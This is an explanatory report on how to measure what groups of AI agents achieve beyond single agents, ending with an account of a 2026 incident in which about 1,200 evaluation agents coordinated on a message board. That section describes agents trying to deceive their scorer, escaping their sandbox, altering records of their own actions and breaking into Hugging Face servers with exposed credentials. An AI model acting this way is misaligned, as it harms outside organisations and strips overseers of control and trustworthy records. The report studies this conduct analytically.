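# What groups of AI agents can achieve together that one agent cannot: the evidence and how it is measured

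## What would count as a group of AI agents doing what none could do alone?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a common task or in a common environment. Companies already use such groups to research questions on the web, write software and search it for security flaws. Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the agents working together and how much comes from the extra computing power they use. The dispute became more pressing in August 2026, when investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined a case in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) credits that group with results that no member could have reached alone. Judging such a claim requires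 knowing what a single agent is and what limits it.

### What an agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the scaffold, runs it in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The scaffold also supplies instructions and often some form of memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together.

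One model can run as many copies at once, called instances, each with its own task and history. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), only the context, the scaffold and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another, and agents that match in all three tend to behave alike. In one of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their code branches. A large group of instances may therefore have far fewer distinct points of view than members.

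Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens fill about 500 pages. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, and it has a hard limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a kind of working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's current flagship, gives the limit as 1,050,000 tokens, or about 2,600 pages by the same estimate. The transcripts that METR studied, each a record of one agent's reasoning, actions and tool results, often ran to many millions of tokens, more than even this window can hold. Once the history no longer fits, the scaffold has to cut or condense it, so a transcript can contain a great deal that the agent can no longer see.

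The budget is the limit on the tokens, time or money an agent may use on its task. OpenAI charges $10 for every million tokens GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 for every million it writes, with a surcharge on very long prompts. When the budget runs out, the run ends, and the agent loses anything it had worked out but not stored outside its context.

### How people arrange agents in groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts groups by who can send messages to whom. In the simplest arrangement, agents work in parallel without any contact, and a program collects their outputs. In the version the researchers tested, the program only joins the outputs together and does not compare them. These agents are a group only in the sense that there are several of them. They are useful for comparison because whatever they achieve beyond a single agent cannot come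 from talking to each other.

Another common design puts a coordinator over subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in detail. The coordinator plans how to answer a user's question and saves the plan to memory, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, each with a separate context window and a part of the question to research. They report to the coordinator, which either writes the answer or creates more subagents.

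Agents can also work as peers, in rounds of debate or on a shared forum where any of them may post. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum, an identical prompt and a virtual machine each. A group can also combine peer discussion with a hierarchy. In another Anthropic experiment, the agents shared a forum, but the prompt made one of them "CEO" and instructed the rest to take assignments from it. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which means passing messages, from coordination, which means directing who does what. The distinction is useful because agents can exchange many messages and still duplicate one another's work.

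### Faster, more often, or otherwise out of reach

The statement that agents did together what none could do alone can mean several things, and people slide between them easily.

Saying that a group did what one agent could not may mean only that the group was faster. Anthropic cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90% by having the coordinator start three to five subagents at once and letting each subagent use three or more tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so not all of that saving comes from using a group. In any case, a group can only be faster than a single agent at work the single agent could eventually finish.

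Saying that a group did what no agent could do alone may mean that the group succeeded more often. On an internal Anthropic research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, all models from mid-2025, did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 by itself. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers, and the single agent, which searched slowly and one step at a time, did not. The example doesn't rule out that the single agent would have finished the list with more time. Anthropic explains that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while agents in general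 use about four times as many.

A stricter version requires the group to outperform the best single agent on the same total budget, which *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls "budgeted synergy". This is more than many comparisons show, but it leaves open how the single agent would perform with twice the budget.

The strongest claim is that a group achieved something a single agent could not achieve with any budget. This is hard to prove because it covers budgets that nobody has tried. One way to support it is to keep increasing a lone agent's budget, show that its results level off, and show that the group's results end up above that level. The other is to argue that some rule or circumstance in the set-up bars a lone agent whatever its budget. Both arguments hold only for a given model with given tools and permissions. For example, giving the lone agent one more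 password may remove a barrier that looked absolute.

### Where a group's advantage can come from

A group can succeed more often than one agent simply by making more attempts, even if its members never help each other. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, which Anthropic describes as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, 22 of them bring the chance to about 90%. Instances of the same model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the real gain is often smaller. One agent with the group's whole budget could also make the 22 attempts itself, one after another, unless the rules allow it only a single try. A higher success rate that comes from more attempts is therefore weak evidence that a group can do what one agent cannot.

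Agents must communicate to pool their partial results. Two friends stuck on different corners of the same crossword can compare grids, and the letters one has found help the other solve the remaining clues. Sharing can make a large difference. If a task needs three discoveries, and any one run has an independent 10% chance of making each of them, the chance that at least one of thirty isolated runs makes all three is about 3%. If the thirty runs share what they find, the chance that they have all three between them is about 88%, for the same amount of work. But a single agent with thirty times the budget might do just as well by keeping good notes and building on its earlier results, so this calculation doesn't show that a group is better than one long run.

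Members may also have different information or access. If one neighbour has the key to a shed and another knows the code for its alarm, together they can fetch the mower without setting off the alarm, and neither could do so alone. Combined evidence can also be far more informative than its separate pieces. Suppose three people each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help, but knowing all three gives the answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if every member holds the same evidence, discussion adds no information about the answer, because a message can contain no more information about it than its sender had. The proof assumes ideal reasoners who get no outside feedback. Real models may still benefit from discussion because it lets them think for longer, and agents with tools can start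 out identical and return from separate searches with different evidence.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers groups most defensible where the members really differ, for instance in permissions, models, sensors or expertise. Even then, it matters why they differ. In Anthropic's tests, four agents each held some facts that the others lacked and had to choose between two options. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The group's members lacked access to each other's facts, which someone could have given them directly.

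Some tasks involve more material than fits in one agent's context. A group can divide the material among subagents, each of which reads its share and returns a summary, though Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax", since a summary always leaves something out. The coordinator also has a context limit and cannot read arbitrarily many messages, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* notes, so at some point adding agents stops helping. According to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), teams can become competitive with a single agent when the single agent uses a long context poorly. But a single agent can also work around the context limit by reading the material in portions and keeping notes. The limit is absolute only for tasks that require seeing all the material at once, which no member of a group can do either.

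A group can also continue a task after one member's run ends. If that agent leaves a record in a file or post that outlasts the run, another instance with budget left can take up the work. It is debatable whether this requires a group. In an engineering post on applications that take hours to build, Anthropic describes a coding agent that works in sessions and passes structured notes from one session to the next. This could be seen as several agents working in turn or as one agent that keeps notes. A fair test of a group should therefore let the lone agent keep notes between sessions too.

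The last source of advantage is an experiment that ruins one agent's own task but informs the rest of the group. METR calls such tests self-risking experiments. An agent that ruins its task to learn something has usually lost the chance to use what it learned, and an agent whose run stops when it submits its work cannot observe what happens to that work afterwards. In both cases, agents that are still running can observe the result and use it. Of all the sources of advantage, this one gives the best argument for greater reach, because a larger budget would not remove a lone agent's obstacle, which is the loss of its task or the end of its run. This advantage also depends on the rules, since an evaluator could remove much of that obstacle by letting the agent return to a saved copy of its task and remember what it had learned.

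### The claim of August 2026

METR claims several times, with varying confidence, that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. In its summary, METR says this without qualification about milestones, meaning intermediate results that one can check separately from final success. Later, it extends the claim to "even very long-lived agents" of similar ability and adds the word "likely". In the section on collaboration, it says the investigators believe the claim is true in many cases.

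According to a footnote, it is hard to know without further experiments how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never reached their overall goal in the period that METR studied. The footnote states without qualification that a lone agent could not have done some kinds of experiment. That part of the claim looks solid because it follows from the set-up. The rest is the judgement of informed people about how far one agent would have got with a very long run. METR could not test this with the model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

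The judgement may well be right, but it needs a comparison to support it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a group with a gain only if it beats a competitor with at least as large a budget. Here, that competitor would be a single agent of the same ability, with the group's entire budget, working towards the same milestones.

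## How can a test separate coordination from extra computation?

A group of 45 agents has 45 times the computing budget of any one of them, so we would expect it to achieve more. To find out what communication adds, an evaluator has to compare the group with systems that have the same total budget but do not communicate.

### The two baselines

There are two natural competitors. The separate-agents baseline is the same number of agents with the same total budget and no way to exchange messages. The evaluator keeps the best of their results, or all the distinct ones if the task is to find as many things as possible. The single-agent baseline is one agent with the whole budget of the group. The coordination gain is what the communicating group achieves beyond the better of the two:

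coordination gain = group's result − max(separate agents' result, single agent's result)

A test needs both baselines because which one is stronger depends on the task. On competitive programming problems, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that many independent attempts consistently beat an agent that kept revising its work at the same cost. The agents often spent much of their budget on unproductive revisions. The study tested only one scaffold and does not extend this finding to interactive work such as software engineering. When a task builds up over many steps, one long run can build on its earlier results, which separate short runs cannot do.

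The meaning of "the same budget" also matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources an evaluator might hold equal: thinking tokens (those a model spends on reasoning before it answers), total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts and the number of calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, but exact equality isn't necessary. A test can still confirm a gain if the group beats a baseline that used more resources, and it can rule one out if a baseline that used no more does at least as well as the group.

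In a study by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, single runs were right 67.0% of the time on average, and groups of five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the answers that the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The vote was more accurate than the debate and used less computation, so the debate had no coordination gain on those tests.

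Many published comparisons don't allow this check because they don't report token usage. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, assumes that token usage is high whenever a paper omits it.

### What many attempts achieve without any communication

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is

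1 − (1 − p)^k

If one agent has a 0.02 probability of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 45 separate agents solves it is about 60%. A communicating group of 45 that solved the problem 60% of the time would succeed thirty times as often as a single agent, even though communication had not improved its success rate.

When a task produces a score instead of a pass or a fail, the separate-agents baseline is the expected best score among k runs. An evaluator can estimate it from one pool of runs by averaging the best score over every possible subset of k runs. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is roughly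 μ + σ√(2 ln k) when k is large, so it grows very slowly as k increases. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 50 separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

On tasks with several steps, the choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose a task has three steps, each try at a step succeeds with probability 0.1, and each agent gets three tries. One agent finishes only if all three tries succeed, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. For 45 separate agents, the formula gives about a 4% chance that at least one finishes. If the agents instead share solutions, all 45 try the first step, pass on any solution found, and go on to the next. At least one of the 45 tries at a step succeeds about 99% of the time, so the group finishes all three steps about 97% of the time.

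The group has a large advantage over separate agents, raising the chance of finishing from 4% to 97%, but it has no coordination gain. One agent with 45 times the budget can make 45 tries at each step and keep whatever works, which also gives it about a 97% chance of finishing. If it moved on as soon as it solved a step and saved the spare tries for later steps, its chance would exceed 99.9%, though a well-organised group could do the same.

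The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of working and is independent of the others, which is optimistic for a lone agent as well as for copies of one model. It also assumes that agents recognise a solved step when they have one, that sharing costs nothing, and that the lone agent keeps its solutions and doesn't get worse as its history grows. Finally, an agent that fails must be able to try again. If it can't, the comparison comes out very differently:

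| Set-up | Agents can retry after a failure | A failure ends that agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with three tries | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 45 separate agents with three tries each | 4% | 4% |
| 45 agents that share solved steps | 97% | 86% |
| One agent with 135 tries | 97% | 0.1% |

The 86% figure applies when the agents take turns. Each failure then removes one agent, and the group succeeds if it solves all three steps before losing all 45. A lone agent's chance of success stays at 0.1% however large its budget, because its first failure eliminates it. A group has the same kind of advantage in experiments that put the agent running them at risk.

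### What groups gain at equal budgets

In question answering, teams showed little advantage over a single agent with the same limit on thinking tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team at limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens, using questions that required combining several facts. Across two sets of questions and four models, all now more than a year old, the single agent averaged 41.8% at 1,000 tokens, and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for the models to reason usefully. The single agent also tended to use fewer of its allotted tokens, which strengthens the evidence against a gain from using a team.

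A group had little to offer under these conditions, since the agents had no tools and could not bring back new evidence. Teams did better when the researchers damaged the input. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that passed the question along in steps beat the single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, including this one, supports the same conclusion. A team beat a single quick answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared when the model could make several independent attempts. Against baselines with several attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures can't be generalised to the whole field.

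Dividing up roles does not automatically help either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With equal numbers of model calls, the team had no significant advantage. Even when the team used two to three times as much computation, it only tied the single agent, with both scoring 0.739.

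Groups do much better on long tasks where agents can run experiments and check their progress. Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, from speeding up code for graphics chips to formalising mathematical proofs. Throughout, the agents could use a scorer, a program that grades attempts. Each agent ran for 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Teams of ten had a forum and no assigned roles, and a team's score was that of its best submission.

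On eight of the 12 tasks, a team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, the average agent scored 52.1 out of 100, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. With 100 agents, the best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. The largest difference was on a mathematical formalisation task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best separate agent 19.0. This is good evidence that communication can add something that extra attempts do not. But more communication was not always better, as one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and worse than 100 separate agents on two of them.

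Wang and colleagues tested the single-agent baseline much less thoroughly. One agent would have to work for 120 hours to match the total working time of a team of ten, but they compared only 6 hours with 12, and only on the network task. Doubling the time raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours each raised it by 5.4 points. The lone agent seems to have been levelling off, as one would expect if a group could achieve more than any single run. But one doubling, on one task and with one small model, can't show that ten or a hundred times the budget would make no difference.

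*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) comes closer to a full single-agent baseline. A team and a solo agent each tried to speed up the same starting software for an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the solo agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, had reached a speed-up of 1.65 times and the team 2.13 times. That would be a substantial gain over one agent with a strong recent model, but the comparison appears to rest on a single run of each. It also does not show how several agents working separately would have done with the same money.

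### When time matters more than tokens

A fair objection to all of these comparisons is that people often care more about when a result arrives than about how many tokens it took. In the three-step example, the group needs only three rounds of work, while the lone agent may have to make 135 tries one after another, and its answer may come too late to be useful.

A deadline can even prevent one agent from spending the group's budget. In a second test in *Evolving Agent Teams*, a solo agent and a team each had $1,000 and 20 hours. The solo agent spent only $200, while the team spent $509 and achieved an average speed-up of 1.083 times over a starting version that was already well optimised. When each had spent $200, their results were close. Most of the team's advantage therefore came from its ability to spend more before the deadline.

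Coordination can save a lot of time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared three ways of using more computation on 12 benchmarks: letting one agent think for longer, running eight independent agents and selecting among their answers, and letting a lead agent hire eight others. All three improved on an ordinary single agent by similar amounts. The lead agent and its hires took about a third as long as extended thinking and less than 60% as long as the independent agents. The researchers calculated these times by assuming that every agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, then adding the measured time for tools. On HealthBench, where trials take less than three minutes, the lead agent and its hires were three times slower than a single agent because hiring and coordinating took up so much of the time.

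That exception makes sense given how the time for parallel work adds up. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a parallel stage as taking as long as its slowest worker, plus the time agents lose repeating exploration and reconciling their results. Splitting the work saves time only if this total is shorter than the time needed to do the parts in sequence.

Measures of parallel work can be misleading. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines "parallelism gain" as the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the time that actually passed. If ten agents spend the same hour doing identical work, their parallelism gain is about ten, even though one agent would have finished just as soon. To show that the group saved time, the evaluator must also time a single agent on the same task.

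The objection is a reason for reporting results at equal time as well as equal cost, but not for dropping the baselines. When time matters most, the separate-agents baseline is the important one, because separate agents can spend the same budget in the same time as the group.

### Finding out where a gain comes from

Even a group that beats both baselines may have succeeded for reasons other than communication between its members. The most direct way to check is to run the same group again with messages blocked. If the result gets worse, communication caused the difference. The agents in the blocked group should be free to use the tokens they would have used on messages, and their instructions have to make sense without partners. An agent told to wait for an assignment, for example, will do badly alone regardless of its ability.

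Blocking messages can show that communication matters, but not whether the content of the messages does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore added a placebo, in which agents received messages of similar length from a different question. Five agents shared some evidence that pointed to a wrong answer, and each also held part of the evidence for the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote among agents that did not communicate but used nearly the same number of tokens. With the placebo messages, agents chose correctly 24.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four options, so the debate's advantage over the vote does not show that agents pooled their evidence. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

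Judging by the logs, disruption alone may have helped more than the evidence in the debate. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong answer, the agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, against 63% when it read placebo messages. The experiment used a small, old model (Llama 3.1 8B), and the placebo runs used 48% more tokens, so the numbers are unlikely to hold for current systems. Tests of those systems probably still need a placebo.

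An evaluator can also change who talks to whom. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned the work and collected the reports, the teams did worse than both the forum teams and the separate agents on all three reported tasks. The agents still communicated, but they could share findings only through a coordinator that kept them waiting.

If the task is to find many things, such as flaws in software, the evaluator can count how many were found by both the group and the separate agents, and how many by only one side. For this to be fair, both sides must have searched the same places. When Anthropic compared 45 agents on a shared forum with separate agents, each separate agent had its own section of the code. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* explains that one line in the graph of the results counts only what the 45 agents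 found in those sections. Without such a restriction, a group can appear to be better at searching when it has only searched more widely.

If separate agents keep finding the same flaws, a group might find more by dividing up the code. But a simple program that gives each agent a different section might do as well, without any conversation between agents. It is harder to show that only a group could have found a particular flaw. Even if 45 separate agents all miss it, each may have had about a 6.4% chance of finding it, since at that rate all 45 would miss it about one time in twenty. Two runs of the same group will also produce different lists of flaws, so the evaluator needs to know how much the lists vary between runs with the same setup.

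Information theory offers a different way to ask whether a group is more than its members. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose dividing up the information that agents' actions carry about an outcome. For two agents with actions X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the division is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

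Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the puzzle about an odd number of heads, with two coins instead of three. Neither X₁ nor X₂ alone helps to guess Y, but together they determine it, so the one bit of information they carry about Y is entirely synergistic.

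A single agent that sees both bits can work out Y immediately, so synergy can be as high as possible while the coordination gain is zero.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react identically, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to adjust differently. Riedl ran 600 groups with GPT-4.1. A third received plain instructions, a third had a persona for each agent, and a third had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

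One of the tests asks how well the group's current error V predicts its next error, and subtracts what each agent's own guess X predicts separately:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V next)

A positive S indicates synergy. To guard against chance patterns, Riedl compared the results with data in which the guesses were shuffled between agents or shifted in time. After correcting for bias, the typical value of S was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the shuffle test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between the sets of instructions. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy. Riedl interprets this combination as agents sharing a goal while playing different parts.

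Riedl states that the study does not try to show that a team beats a solo agent. In this game a team probably wouldn't, since one agent that could name the total itself could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. The measure can detect a pattern of dependence between agents, but the result varies with how the analyst defines the parts, the outcome and the time scale. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more variables, so for larger groups analysts must use pairs, triplets or summaries. The measure may be most useful where a baseline is impossible. For tasks that no single agent can attempt, Riedl and Rosas suggest putting groups together at random and rating the members' skills on other tasks.

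Milestone scoring is more practical for long tasks that agents rarely finish. In the three-step example, one agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so measuring its success rate directly would take many thousands of runs. About a hundred tries at each step would roughly estimate the agent's 10% chance of completing it. If the steps are independent, the evaluator could then multiply the three estimates to get the overall success rate.

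Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, use milestones to evaluate teams on tasks such as writing research proposals, coding and building in the game Minecraft. A language model watches the run and records which milestones the team reaches and which agents contributed. Each agent's score is the share of all milestones it contributed to, and the team's score is the average over its agents:

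KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where N is the number of agents, M the number of milestones and nⱼ the number to which agent j contributed. This measures participation as well as progress. If five agents divide ten milestones equally and reach them all, the team scores 0.2. If all five work on every milestone, it scores 1, and so does one agent that reaches all ten alone. To find a coordination gain, an evaluator should count the milestones reached and ignore how many agents had a hand in each.

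A high score for teamwork does not show that a team did its task well. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model grade communication and planning. In Minecraft, teams using Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 out of 100 for coordination, the highest of the three Llama models reported, but 0.21 out of 100 on the task.

Milestones can support a claim of coordination gain if the evaluator fixes them in advance and scores both baselines on the same list. Choosing them afterwards from a group's transcripts favours the group, because the list will consist of milestones the group happened to reach. A lone agent might have taken a different route that required none of them.

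## What did about 1,200 agents achieve together in July 2026?

The July 2026 case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Within a week, about 1,200 of the agents taking the test had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The group obtained some information that no agent could have obtained alone. It is much less certain that the rest of what the group did, including the break-in, required more than one agent.

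### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw offers no route to the flag. This was unintended, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The two figures are hard to reconcile, since every impossible task should be unsolved. Either the 30–40% estimate is too high, or models had obtained some flags in unintended ways. The unsolved tasks led agents to turn to the group. They made up 22% of the evaluation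 but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. Before the July attack, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels instead, and the training process had reinforced this behavior.

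Two features of the evaluation made matters worse. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It had also given some agents enough budget to run for days, and agents that could reason more were more likely to end up on the board.

### From a request for help to an attack

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another messages since May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the internal service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the service, erasing the old messages in the process. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood the significance of the messages.

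OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where others could find it, which started the main message board. Some agents had already been using another board for about five hours, but that agent did not know about it. Three hours after its request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within an hour of the request, one agent suggested a way to work out the correct flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. (The agents' beliefs and hopes reported here come from their written reasoning.) Most of what the agents did next was an effort to get around this check. OpenAI had not set up any such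 check, and METR understands that the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's research and became a leading coordinator, assigning other agents to projects to deceive the scorer. Over the following days, agents left the isolated environment that OpenAI had built for them and tampered with some records of their own actions.

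On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that someone had left exposed online, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent gained access to some data on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. By then, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

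Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly. METR found that agents were more commonly motivated by information about the scorer than by finding answers to their tasks, the motive Fortune (2026) had reported in July. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer's code or in access to it, 89 had expressed an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 had mentioned helping their peers. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

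At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

By that time, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Of these, 7,677 (44%) took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

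Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents these were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation on 20 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

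### Discoveries that one agent made and others used

METR lists milestones in four areas. Agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, learned something about the scorer, developed tools for altering records, and set up shared infrastructure such as better internet access. METR thinks a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have done this work in the same period. The list does not include the break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious thing the agents did.

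Much of the group's progress came from discoveries by single agents. One agent suggested how to work out the flags, and one found the credentials. OpenAI credits a single instance of the research model with the main chain of steps in the break-in. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account, in which different agents gained the first access to data and ran the first commands, and with OpenAI's own chronology, in which agents reused credentials that others had posted. Still, neither OpenAI's account nor METR's shows that any single step in the break-in was beyond one agent.

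When one agent can make a discovery alone, the board contributes by spreading it. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In the project to alter records, at least a dozen agents worked on the methods and nearly a hundred reproduced them. But if many agents try the same thing, one may well succeed without help.

Direct evidence shows that agents could make some of these discoveries separately. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two agents independently gained the same unauthorised access to the machines running their tests. METR found at least three agents that seem to have altered their records before the agent whose method spread did. This evidence doesn't show that separate agents would have made every discovery, and the rarer ones may have depended on hints from the board. For example, the search for Hugging Face credentials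 began because the board's founder had asked whether anyone had some.

The evaluation may have included a rough version of the separate-agents baseline, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 used the board. If none of the others got nearly as far, that would suggest that communication mattered. METR analyzed only agents that used the board, so its analysis doesn't show whether any of the others did. The comparison would have been biased against the others anyway, because agents with unsolved tasks and large budgets were more likely to find the board.

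If each of the 1,200 agents had run for just one day, a lone agent would need a run of more than three years to do the same amount of work. By then Hugging Face would probably have replaced its credentials and fixed the weaknesses. METR's claim is about what agents could do in the period it studied, and it is quite plausible that no lone agent could have done as much in that time. But separate agents working in parallel would also have had much of this speed advantage.

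### Work that continued after a run ended

In the handover on 9 July, the board let one agent build on another's work. The founder, whose budget was running low, sent its successor a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor's reasoning shows that it skipped one line of investigation because the file listed it as already covered.

The board also protected agents from losing their own work. The computers they ran on sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier point. Anything on the board survived, and some agents began to back up their notes there. After one reset, an agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

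The clearest example of later agents building on an earlier run's work dates from after the period METR studied. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that agents in the earlier incident had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the internal service that had hosted the board.

This made the group hard to stop by ending individual runs. The leading coordinators disappeared on 12 July, but other agents carried on. On 13 July they gained administrator access to the internal service for the first time since OpenAI had replaced it. A single agent with the whole group's budget might have lost all its work if its run had ended the same way, unless someone could restart it from saved notes.

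The handovers show that the group could get further than any one member's budget allowed, but they give little evidence of what a single agent could have done with all of those budgets combined.

### Information available only after an agent's run was over

The best evidence for METR's claim comes from the agents' experiments on the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its work, and submitting ended the agent's run, so neither a lone agent nor agents working separately could learn what the scorer did.

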